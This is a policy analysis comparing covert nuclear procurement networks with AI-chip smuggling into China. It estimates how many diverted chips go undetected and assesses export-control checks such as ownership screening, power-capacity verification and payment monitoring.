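| Relabelling | Centrifuge parts became "used machinery" | Nvidia goods became "SANDKYAN" products |
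| Insider at the supplier | Qiang Hu, sales manager at MKS Shanghai | Liaw and Chang at Super Micro, and a Nvidia manager in Taiwan, all allegedly |

Front companies that buy AI chips have an easier lie to tell than Iraq's nuclear procurement agents did. The agents had to give a civilian reason for wanting ring magnets or rotor steel, and a specialist could sometimes see through it. A front company buying chips can truthfully say that the customer will use them to run AI models. It has to lie only about who the customer is and where the chips are going, so the order contains no technical clue to the diversion.

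Order size is also a weaker warning sign for AI servers. Iran's buyers had to keep their transducer orders small, whereas Company-1 allegedly transferred half a billion dollars' worth of servers in three weeks. Legitimate data-centre companies place orders on that scale, and Southeast Asia has many of them.

Transit countries are more convincing as final destinations for AI chips than they were for centrifuge parts. Dubai had no centrifuge plant to use the parts passing through it, whereas Malaysia has many data centres. Until 19 November 2026, most companies there could also buy the chips without a licence. EconoTimes describes a Los Angeles case in which the paperwork for shipments to Malaysia and Singapore looked valid when the servers left the United States, and the controls failed later, when the servers were shipped onward.

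Transit countries have become riskier for smugglers. Malaysian law did not cover SCOPE's centrifuge parts, but Singapore has found an offence that applies to diverting AI servers. Its authorities still see only the part of the route that crosses their territory.

Relabelling has had to become more elaborate because someone may inspect the goods after delivery. Cheng could simply scrape the serial numbers off his transducers, since no American inspector was going to visit his customer in Tehran. Sun and his associates allegedly had to display the original machines' serial numbers on replica servers, for auditors who wanted to see hardware. The nearest nuclear parallel is the second set of accounts that Hu's group kept for visiting auditors from MKS headquarters. The replicas also cost money and needed space, and prosecutors now have a recording of the stickers being moved.

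Insiders seem to matter as much as they did in the nuclear cases, but for a different reason. Iraq needed Stemmler and Schaab for their expertise, which a buyer of finished servers doesn't need. An insider at Super Micro or Nvidia can offer supply and a way around the company's own checks, which is much closer to what Hu did at MKS. If the charges are true, some of the people placed to notice warning signs were running the scheme, which is a serious weakness in export controls that rely on the seller to notice them.

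### Private resellers and lawful recipients

State organisations directed the buying for the nuclear programmes in Iraq and Iran. Even the Khan network's dealers, who worked for profit, were filling a government's order. The people charged in the chip cases are mostly executives, brokers and owners of small companies who appear to be motivated mainly by profit. According to the Janford indictment, the Chinese military wants such chips for designing weapons, but this does not show that the state was running the scheme.

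The pattern may partly reflect whom prosecutors can charge. A businessman with an American company, a bank account and a paper trail is an easier target than an intelligence officer who never leaves China. Still, profit-seeking resellers can work without a central plan. They can sell eight chips to a university or thousands to a data centre without caring whether the chips end up in the same place, whereas a state building one large secret cluster would have to bring them together.

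US export controls bind the seller and anyone who re-exports the chips. A Chinese company that buys a restricted server breaks no Chinese law by owning it, though whoever imported it may have broken customs rules. The legality of ownership helps to explain why universities name the chips in contracts and why Sharetronic's purchases appear in tax invoices. Iraq hid its centrifuges from inspectors as well as from suppliers. A state that had signed an agreement limiting AI development would also have reason to hide its chips from inspectors, and records like those C4ADS searched would probably not mention them.

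## Estimating how many diverted AI chips go undetected

Court cases and investigations cover only the smuggling that someone noticed. Any estimate of the total therefore depends largely on a guess about how much went unnoticed.

The most detailed estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's AI computing power. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100, so a newer B200 counts as about 2.5. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's AI computing capacity at the median and most of it at the top of the interval.

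### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI combined two estimates. The first starts with 12 cases involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, that were allegedly diverted or are unaccounted for. The smallest case involves a college student and six chips. Super Micro (141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (111,000) make up almost 90 per cent of the total, and no court has ruled on the full amount in either case. The figure for Megaspeed is its imports minus the roughly 86,000 chips that Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites.

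Epoch AI then applies a discount for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. It assumes that about 80 per cent of what the sources allege is accurate, with a range of 61 to 94 per cent. It also adjusts individual cases, assuming that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers went to China and allowing for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips did.

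The last step is to divide the number of smuggled chips found by the detection rate, which is the share of all smuggled chips that investigators and reporters find. If they find one chip in four, the true total is four times the number found.

A simplified version takes 80 per cent of the 282,000, or about 226,000, and divides it by three possible detection rates. The right-hand column first reduces the two largest cases to three quarters of Super Micro's chips and half of Megaspeed's.

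| Detection rate | Total with the 80 per cent discount only | Total with the two largest cases also cut |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.26 million | 1.53 million |
| 25% | 900,000 | 610,000 |
| 80% | 280,000 | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's own median for this first estimate is about 530,000, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The middle column is too high mainly because it takes the two largest cases nearly at face value. The right-hand column is much closer, but it doesn't match exactly because the full simulation draws a random value for every uncertain quantity, repeats this many times and reports the spread of the results.

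The detection rate affects the total more than anything else in the calculation. Lowering it from 80 per cent to 10 per cent multiplies the total by eight. Moving from the bottom to the top of the range for accuracy raises the total by only about half, and leaving out Megaspeed would cut it by about two fifths.

Nobody has measured how much chip smuggling gets caught. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25 per cent) and corporate fraud (about 33 per cent), which it considers better comparisons than drug smuggling. It also argues that detection should be fairly high because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier sales. Sihai Cheng's case supports this, since prosecutors traced far more pressure transducers to him than he had admitted sending to Iran.

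The published account gives the rate as 10 to 80 per cent with a median of 25 in the main text, but 10 to 60 per cent with a median of 24.5 in a note. It is unclear which range the simulation used. The choice matters mostly at the low end of the total, where a ceiling of 60 per cent would raise the table's figure from 190,000 to about 255,000.

A rate based on tax evasion may also fit badly because a few schemes account for so many of the known chips. Dividing by 25 per cent implies that undetected smuggling is three times the detected amount, equivalent to three more schemes for each known one, including those as large as Super Micro and Megaspeed. Schemes that large are probably easier to catch than small ones, which would make the detection rate higher and the total lower. On the other hand, some detected schemes are not yet public. BIS had put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1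 long before the indictment appeared.

### Counting the dealers in China

The second estimate starts with the dealers who sell smuggled chips in China. Selling them there is legal, so dealers advertise and some talk to reporters. In mid-2024 The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, and The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have restricted chips.

Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, though neither figure is well known. For 2025 it assumed 20 to 200 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It set a higher ceiling for April to July, when the United States had stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, and one dealer reportedly sold almost $400 million of smuggled hardware. It then raised the total, assuming that only about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through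 dealers.

This produced a median of 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The combined figure of 660,000 is an average of the two simulations, weighted toward the first.

The combined interval is narrower than either of the others because a very high result in one simulation rarely coincides with a very high result in the other. But the two estimates rest partly on the same evidence, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million. Five sellers appear in both, and the $1 billion of smuggled chips that the Financial Times reported in mid-2025 may include some of Super Micro's.

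### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It simulated smuggling through shell companies that buy small lots from resellers and through working cloud companies that buy in bulk and send part of the hardware on to China. The study also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stock figures implied that about 100,000 H100s were on offer, but the study called this data patchy and probably unreliable.

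*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, uses the CNAS figure for 2024 and its own simulation for 2025. The medians below are in H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | Not covered | Not covered |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

The first two rows differ for 2024 even though both come from the same work. ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips as one H100, while Epoch AI's conversion accounts for about a third of them being older, slower A100s. Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because it assumes that about half the chips smuggled that year were B200s or B300s.

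The three estimates are close given how uncertain each one is, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because ChinaTalk reused the CNAS result and Epoch AI modelled its dealer estimate on the CNAS method. All three estimates also depend heavily on which cases become public. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 was 240,000 until the Super Micro charges raised it by 30 per cent. Another indictment of that size could raise it by a similar amount.

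None of these totals includes chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. ChinaTalk put the number of rented chips at about a million H100-equivalents, more than twice its estimate for smuggled chips. The rental rule that BIS issued in November 2026 may since have reduced the number rented.

### The gap in Malaysia's trade figures

Customs statistics provide a partial check that doesn't require a detection rate. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz, who also wrote Epoch AI's April estimate, compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

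Freight and insurance cannot explain a sixfold difference, but other innocent causes might explain part of it. Customs services usually record imports by country of origin. If a Malaysian factory sells servers to a distributor in Singapore, which sells them to a Chinese company, Malaysia may record an export to Singapore while China records an import from Malaysia. The two customs services may also classify the same equipment under different product codes, and many servers contain no restricted chips.

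Smuggling would explain why the goods appear in China's figures but not in Malaysia's. Malaysia introduced a permit requirement for shipments of American AI chips in 2025, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), but a Chinese buyer can own the chips legally. A smuggler therefore has a strong reason to lie on the Malaysian paperwork and less reason to lie on the Chinese paperwork.

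Malaysian customs has caught people doing this. In June 2026, officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers worth about 16.7 million Singapore dollars that had been declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The $12.2 million shipment in October had a similar false description. Servers declared as components would probably be missing from a count of server exports. But both seizures came after the two years Juniewicz studied, and together they equal less than 1 per cent of the gap.

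At least one server also apparently took this route. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer had sent the machine to Malaysia.

If the whole $3.2 billion gap were servers like Super Micro's, it would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That is well below 660,000, but Malaysia is only one route. Some of these servers may already be in Epoch AI's list of cases. The gap is far larger than the $13.4 million of restricted chips that C4ADS found in individual shipment records.

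Malaysia could probably settle much of this itself, because its customs service can see which company filed each declaration. In November 2026 a deputy minister told parliament that the government would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

### What could stay hidden when an agreement begins

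Smuggled chips are hidden from American officials, but not necessarily from the Chinese government, which could declare them if it signed an agreement limiting AI development. Inspectors would instead need to find any large stock of chips that a government chose not to declare, including chips it had bought legally.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) approaches this question using Epoch AI's data on who owns the world's AI chips. The data covers 20.2 million H100-equivalents, which the paper calls chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to a named company, leaving 4.5 million, or 22 per cent, untraced.

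Most of the 4.5 million is probably not hidden. About 1.1 million went to Chinese companies through official channels or came from Chinese manufacturers. The other 3.4 million belongs to owners that Epoch AI does not list separately, which it says include smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, research laboratories and businesses that run their own models. The smuggled chips are probably in this group too, because Epoch AI leaves them out of its Chinese total.

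Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is generous because reaching it would require a single owner to control nearly all the missing chips and bring them together unnoticed.

A cluster that size would also be hard to conceal physically. Even 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably spot a data centre above that size if nobody is trying to hide it. They cannot rule out a deliberately hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. The 10-megawatt detection threshold comes from a single analysis of satellite images.

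An author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has drafted an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but adds that nobody really knows. The guess includes chips that states hide before signing and gaming processors that someone might collect and modify. The author expects the number to fall as chips wear out, but knows of no good estimate of how quickly.

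The low end of the guess is tiny compared with what leading AI companies have, but the high end is not. xAI had roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million, much of which they needed to serve customers. A hidden cluster of 500,000 would therefore have been comparable to the largest training clusters of the time.

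It would be less impressive now because, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity that manufacturers sell each quarter is doubling every nine months. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

Even an old and fairly small cluster could be enough to break an agreement, depending on where the limit is. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training runs above a fixed number of operations, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27. The times below assume that each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its peak speed.

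| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9 to 10 months |
| 500,000 | 83 minutes | 2 months |

With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, inspectors could miss 10,000 chips with little risk of a violation. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, which those chips could exceed in three days.

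## What secret buying cost, and whether chips would cost the same

Buying in secret takes a programme more time and money and lowers the quality of what it gets, even when nobody discovers the purchases. If these burdens are heavy enough, export controls can hold a programme back without catching anyone.

### Time

Most of the states that bought centrifuge technology in secret waited years for a result.

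| Country | Buying began | First result | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 1975 | A finished centrifuge design | About 6 |
| Iraq | 1987 | Two test centrifuges | Under 3 |
| Iran | 1987 | A centrifuge running on uranium gas | 12 |
| Libya | 1991 | One centrifuge running without uranium | 9 |

The figure for Pakistan, which Montgomery cites in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, is an estimate by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT.

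Countries that developed their own centrifuges were usually faster than those that bought the technology secretly. In a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), Kemp calculates that programmes without foreign help took an average of 25 months, give or take 11, to get a basic machine ready for mass production. American and British teams that started in 1960 each took about 15 months and never had more than 15 technical staff. Australia's programme was the slowest, at almost six years, but it had only three to six people.

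Export controls and embargoes explain some of the secret buyers' delay. UN embargoes cut off Iraq's deliveries in 1990 and left much of Libya's equipment in Dubai after 1992. But Iran says it had only three researchers on the project until 1993, halfway through its twelve years. Libya received 20 fully assembled centrifuges in 1997 and took up to three years to test one, a delay that export controls can't explain.

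The political scientist Jacques Hymans blames these states' difficulties on rulers who interfere in their scientists' work. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, another political scientist, studied Iraq and Libya and blames leaders who had weakened the institutions that a large technical project depends on. Montgomery cites both in support of the finding that personal dictatorships, except military ones, seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than other regimes but succeed less often. He adds that Pakistan's plutonium and uranium programmes competed harmfully with each other, and that hardly anyone supervised Khan.

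It may not be possible to separate the delay caused by controls from the delay caused by bad management. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp accepts that internal institutions seem to have held back Libya, and possibly Iraq, and that technology barriers can make such weaknesses worse. A badly run organisation that loses a supplier may just wait, while a capable one can change its design, as the Tehran contractor did when he replaced a steel rotor with a carbon-fibre one.

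A chip buyer avoids most of this delay because the servers arrive finished. The buyer still has to build a data centre, but so does a lawful customer. Management would matter more once the data centre is built, because keeping tens of thousands of chips working on one model takes skilled staff. A state without them could waste a cluster much as Libya wasted its centrifuges.

### Money

Khan told the Egyptian newspaper Al-Ahram in 1999 that Pakistan had bought equipment through front companies abroad, including some in Japan and Singapore. These companies added commissions of 15 to 25 per cent to the price, according to *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*. Iraq's London company, TDG, usually charged only 5 per cent, but Iraq secretly owned TDG and was partly paying itself. Iran paid Sihai Cheng 50 to 80 per cent more for pressure transducers than the manufacturer's ordinary customers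 did.

Markups on smuggled chips seem to be at least as high. Epoch AI estimates that resale prices in China can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, though markups vary widely in the cases it takes from press reports. A dealer known as Mike sold about 4,800 chips for $230 million, 28 per cent above their original price of $180 million. Another dealer, Leslie Zhou, sold about 2,000 for $103 million, roughly double their original price.

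These figures aren't quite comparable because Khan was describing a fee for handling an order, while a chip dealer's price also reflects scarcity and would probably fall if China could legally import more chips.

A markup of this size probably wouldn't stop a state. Libya paid the Khan network at least $100 million for a plant that never ran. Doubling the price of chips would do more harm to a company whose competitors pay the normal price than to a government that wants one hidden cluster.

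### Quality

Poor quality harmed the nuclear programmes more than high prices did. Khan's drawings showed an advanced centrifuge that was difficult to make, and they lacked key manufacturing specifications. According to Kemp's chapter in Sokolski's book, Pakistan had to make so many compromises that its machine performed worse than the simpler ones that independent programmes usually built.

Iran and Libya inherited the same centrifuge design, and the network had to replace Iran's defective bellows in 1997. Iran Watch's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran’s Advanced Centrifuges* reports that Iran worked on about 20 types of more advanced centrifuge over two decades and abandoned many of them. For most of that time, it had no robust replacement for its first machine. Secrecy can't fully explain these difficulties, since much of this work took place after inspectors had arrived.

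Secret buyers were also vulnerable to sabotage, as with the disabled spark gaps that Asher Karni sent to Pakistan. Khan's customers all used similar centrifuges, so what Western agencies learned about one programme helped them against another. Montgomery writes that this knowledge aided the sabotage of Iran's enrichment, including by the computer virus Stuxnet.

A smuggled AI chip is normally a genuine product, and the buyer can test it within hours. But the buyer loses the manufacturer's help. A warranty claim would mean giving Nvidia the chip's serial number and possibly its location. Losing software updates should matter less, because anyone can download Nvidia's standard drivers and programming tools. A large buyer could also keep spare servers and train its own repair staff.

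Even routine support can put a smuggler at risk. Epoch AI quotes a press report about a broker calling himself William who arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so big that Nvidia staff had to visit the site to check the installation. Epoch AI still counts the 2,400 chips as diverted, so the visit apparently didn't stop the deal.

### Kemp's argument that states can do without imports

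In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp argues that nearly any state could now build a basic gas centrifuge without foreign assistance or export-controlled materials. If he is right, a determined state doesn't need the purchases that export controls block.

He bases this mainly on the history of a short, simple centrifuge that the Soviet Union perfected in 1953 with the help of captured German and Austrian scientists. One of them, Gernot Zippe, later rebuilt it in the United States. The US government made his reports public between 1958 and 1960, and many other countries worked from them. By Kemp's count in Sokolski's book, 20 countries have acquired centrifuges. Seventeen started with small, simple machines, and 14 developed these without foreign help to a level suitable for making weapons.

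Such a centrifuge needs few controlled goods, mainly rotor materials and the frequency converters that drive the motors, and both have substitutes. British engineers ran their first centrifuges on hi-fi amplifiers and hired unskilled workers to make parts for their pilot plant.

Kemp estimates that 5,000 of these centrifuges could produce about 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year. A workshop with 15 to 30 workers could build that many in a year by making 20 a day. In 1959 a German company offered a similar machine for about $1,800 each in 2012 dollars, so 5,000 would cost about $9 million. That is less than a tenth of what Libya paid, although Libya had ordered better machines and much else. The building, piping and control systems might cost more than the centrifuges.

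He also argues that foreign purchases exposed nuclear programmes. The United States learned about the Soviet centrifuge plants about 34 years after the first large one opened, but it discovered Libya's dealings with Khan because it was already watching Khan. Shutting down black markets could therefore push states towards domestic programmes that are harder to find.

Other specialists think centrifuges are harder to make than this. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on illicit procurement, says that Pakistan, Iran and North Korea could not make them and concentrated on buying abroad. The Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* accepts that making them has become easier, but argues that the necessary parts and machine tools are unusual enough for governments to monitor the trade in them.

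Kemp argues that these states didn't have to buy. He writes that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran, Libya and South Africa had all begun work on their own before outside help arrived, and then came to depend on it. Iraq fits his argument poorly. Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* says that Iraq's programme floundered until disaffected German engineers stepped in, and Kemp himself names Iraq and South Africa as the two countries whose programmes foreign help sped up.

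Published designs may also be less useful than he assumes. In *Examining intangible controls* (2016), Stewart argues that written information alone doesn't give a state the ability to make something. He points to China, which made carbon fibre a priority in its 2011 five-year plan. Chinese companies bought foreign equipment and firms and hired outside experts, but Stewart found that they could still make only the most common industrial grades in quantity. Carbon fibre is much harder to make than an aluminium tube, so this is better evidence about advanced centrifuges than about simple ones.

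A declassified study by Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, supports part of each position. According to the National Security Archive, the company found that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant, but would need help from more experienced countries to do it quickly.

I think the sample is a bigger problem for Kemp than any of these objections.

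Many of the programmes Kemp studied belonged to rich industrial countries such as Britain, France, Sweden, Japan and Australia, which could buy ordinary tools and materials freely. An average of 25 months may not be a useful guide to how long a poorer state under embargo would take. Kemp replies that machine tools, computers and published research have all improved since the 1960s and 1970s, when most of these programmes began.

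Montgomery accepts Kemp's estimate for Pakistan but is more optimistic. Because Khan's customers struggled with a bad design and left a trail of purchases, Montgomery considers the spread of these centrifuges a net success for nonproliferation. North Korea fits this conclusion less well, since it chose the better P-2 design and was probably making the parts domestically by 2009. Its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, however.

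Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that Kemp still considers export controls useful against more powerful centrifuges and other routes to a bomb. Controls probably slowed the states most dependent on imports, including some that most worried Western governments. They would do much less to slow a competent state that was content with a simple centrifuge.

### Could a state make its own AI chips?

Kemp's argument depends on a simple version of the machine that most states can build, and AI chips currently have no such version. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a secret factory could not produce leading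 AI chips today, because it would have to be too large and complex.

Supply controls should therefore work better on AI chips than on centrifuges. China is the main exception because it has its own chip industry. If it joined an agreement, inspectors would have to watch its chip factories as well as its imports.

Kemp's argument could become more relevant to chips. He observed that the technology needed for nuclear weapons had stayed the same while states became more capable. The best AI chips keep improving, so a latecomer would struggle to catch up. But older chips could be enough to break an agreement that sets a fixed limit on computing. Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret chip factories to become feasible if the computing needed for a violation falls far enough. Even then, they think the factories would be easier to find than the data centres using the chips.

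### Which differences help the buyer?

Missing one kind of centrifuge part can leave a buyer with nothing usable, as Libya found with its rotors, whereas a chip buyer who receives half an order can still run a cluster half the size. But centrifuge parts came from workshops in many countries, while nearly all advanced AI chips pass through one manufacturer. Overall, the buyer's need for a single finished product therefore helps those trying to detect secret purchases, as long as someone records where the chips go after they leave the manufacturer.

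The quantities needed also make covert chip buying easier to detect, though less than one might expect. A large AI cluster needs thousands of identical chips, but a centrifuge plant needs huge numbers of some parts too, such as the ring magnets that Iran tried to buy. A chip buyer can also combine servers of the same model from dozens of resellers without worrying about whether the parts fit.

Centrifuges stay useful for decades, but AI chips fall behind quickly because newer ones are so much faster. A buyer who wants to keep up has to place new orders every few years and risk exposure each time. These repeat orders make secret buying easier to detect, but they would help less under an agreement with a fixed limit.

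The size of the legal market helps the buyer. Even 100,000 H100-equivalents would be only 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million in Koopmanschap and Barten's data. At present the market's size probably matters more than the other three differences, because it gives a front company a believable reason to buy. An agreement that capped new AI data centres would shrink legal demand and make a large order stand out again.

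### A hidden order for 100,000 H100-equivalents

A hidden buyer who wants 100,000 H100-equivalents could buy 100,000 H100s or about 40,000 B200s. The rough prices below come from Epoch AI's values for smuggling cases in 2024 and 2025.

| | 100,000 H100s | 40,000 B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-chip servers | 12,500 | 5,000 |
| Manufacturer's price | $2.5 billion | $1.5 to $1.8 billion |
| Price at 1.5 to 2 times that | $3.8 to $5 billion | $2.3 to $3.5 billion |
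| Orders of 250 chips | 400 | 160 |
| Orders of 2,400 chips | 42 | 17 |
| Orders of 7,000 chips | 15 | 6 |
| Orders of 10,000 chips | 10 | 4 |

The order sizes come from known cases. A Chinese dealer told The New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. William's order was for 2,400, Hao Global agreed to buy more than 7,000, and Epoch AI lists about 10,000 for the Aperia case in Singapore, which may have involved several orders.

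Some chips would probably never arrive. Citing the plea agreement, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 of Hao Global's chips as having reached China. If the same share of every order arrived, the buyer would need about 56 orders of 7,000 chips instead of 15, although it might not have to pay for all of them.

A buyer with help inside a server maker might need only one supplier. Epoch AI estimates that the servers in the Super Micro case were equal to about 141,000 H100s, more than the 100,000 this buyer wants. At the alleged pace of $510 million of servers in three weeks, the buyer would have them all in about ten weeks.

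Without such help, the buyer has to choose between many small orders and a few large ones. Suppose each order for 250 H100s has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing the buyer. The buyer would have less than a 2 per cent chance of completing 400 such orders unnoticed. Fifteen orders for 7,000 each would carry the same overall risk only if each had nearly a one in four chance of exposing the buyer. Real orders aren't independent, since a reseller who has accepted a front company once will probably accept it again, and discovering one small order might not reveal the others. Still, splitting a purchase reduces the risk only if small orders are much safer than large ones. They were much safer when Iran bought transducers, but a seller of AI chips has far less reason than a transducer seller to question an order for thousands.

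## Spotting illicit AI chip orders before they ship

So many legitimate companies want AI chips that an order rarely reveals a hidden customer. Checks before delivery have to focus on the buyer: who owns it, what business it does, whether it could use what it ordered and where its money comes from. If these checks fail, getting the chips back is very hard.

Avellar and Grunewald rate several of these checks against three kinds of adversary: well-funded organisations linked to a state, companies that buy through shell companies, and brokers who exist to supply forbidden customers. All three would find a high-rated check hard to evade. A medium-rated check gives real assurance, but a sophisticated buyer can get round it. A moderately resourced buyer can defeat a low-rated check used on its own. None of the checks they list for use before delivery rates higher than medium. They based the ratings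 on their judgement, not on tests.

### Who owns the buyer

Sellers already ask for a customer's name, address, incorporation date and accounts. For risky orders, Avellar and Grunewald also want the seller or an outside auditor to identify parent companies, directors, large shareholders and the people who ultimately control the business. The seller would check the names against US blacklists, using commercial software that searches company filings for hidden links. They rate this check as medium.

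Searching for names could have exposed Iraq's purchase of Matrix Churchill, because the company's chairman also ran the Iraqi state enterprise Nassr. The British government blocked aid for Iraq's carbon-fibre project in Northern Ireland once it learned who the shareholders were.

A closer look at Megaspeed, the Singaporean data-centre company, might have raised questions about who was in charge. Its chief executive later gave police inaccurate information about her role, and she could have told a seller the same thing. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) makes this point about end-use certificates, which are only the buyer's description of itself and which anyone planning a diversion will falsify.

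The search software can only flag what is in its data, and the blacklists lag behind events. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that some Chinese buyers joined the Pentagon's list of alleged military companies only after the Commerce Department had approved their licences. A check before the sale also can't detect a later change of owner.

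Sellers may skip the work, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing them too, an idea they also rate as medium. BIS would compare the sellers' customer reports with licences and shipping records, and look for large customers with no report.

### What the buyer does and what it could run

An auditor can compare the declared use of the chips with the buyer's registry filings, annual reports and financial statements. Janford Realtor, the Florida property company with no property deals, would have failed immediately. But Avellar and Grunewald rate this check low, because a smuggler can set up or buy a company in a suitable business. The SCOPE factory in Malaysia would have passed, since it was a real engineering company that used aluminium.

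A harder test is whether the buyer could run what it has ordered. BIS guidance already lists an order that doesn't fit the buyer's needs as a red flag. A seller could ask for the electricity contract, the lease, the floor plan and evidence of paying customers, then confirm them with the utility and landlord. Avellar and Grunewald do not rate this check separately.

Megaspeed's 136,000 chips, in eight-chip servers drawing 10 kilowatts each, would need about 170 megawatts before cooling. Comparing that figure with the power available at Megaspeed's data centres would have shown how many chips it could not yet be using. But the chips arrived over more than two years, so someone would have had to add up the orders first.

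A shortfall doesn't prove that an order is illicit, because honest companies also buy chips before their buildings are ready. A seller could deal with this by delivering servers only as the buyer's power supply comes on, though customers who fear a shortage would object.

A similar question, such as how many medical cleaning systems it made, would have been awkward for Racy System Integration, the Chinese front company that supposedly needed pressure transducers for those systems. But the sales manager who should have asked was part of the scheme, and Super Micro's alleged insiders would have had the same reason to keep quiet. A smuggler with a real data centre can also show it to two sellers, and a state could provide a real site with a real power supply, then move the servers after delivery.

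### Pooling suspicious enquiries

The vacuum-equipment maker Leybold could recognise a refused buyer who came back under another name, but its records did nothing to warn other manufacturers.

Chip sellers have the same problem, since a reseller may not know that Nvidia has already turned a buyer away. The number of refused customers has probably grown a lot this year. The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Nvidia more than halved the number of Asian customers cleared to buy its AI chips.

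A pooled system would need each seller to send BIS the name, address, contact details and quantity requested from every enquiry it refused. BIS could then warn other sellers when the same details turned up again. CNAS has proposed a related duty to notify BIS whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or transferred to a new owner. That would cover completed sales, including the resales that BIS now struggles to follow.

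The government also has to share information with sellers. *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence* (Chung, 2025) suggests declassifying warnings about diversion hubs, buying patterns and the names that shell companies tend to use. Leybold largely lacked such warnings in the early 1990s.

Shipping companies could report too. In *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, Harithas proposes that BIS certify distributors and that sellers use only approved carriers. These carriers would have to tell BIS about any shipment that failed to arrive on time. Such reports might catch a small reseller whose goods disappear in transit, but they would not have caught the Super Micro servers, which allegedly reached the declared buyer before being repacked for China.

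Pooling sellers' reports works only if someone becomes suspicious. It would also pass on mistakes. A seller may refuse an honest start-up because of its odd ownership structure, and every other seller could then refuse it too. The start-up would need some way to clear its name.

### Payment monitoring

Banks see who pays for an order, often before the goods move. The US Treasury's financial intelligence office already tracks suspicious money flows, and Chung wants BIS to see its warnings while reviewing licences.

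In the Janford case, the money allegedly came from China, while the contracts named end users in Malaysia and Thailand. Neither fact alone is strong evidence of wrongdoing, but a reviewer who had both before shipment would have had good reason to stop the order. However, the bank had the payment records, while the seller had the contracts.

BNL's Atlanta branch also financed Iraq's purchases while learning little or nothing about the goods. But smugglers worry about bank records, so Sihai Cheng's supplier of pressure transducers took payment through a relative's company.

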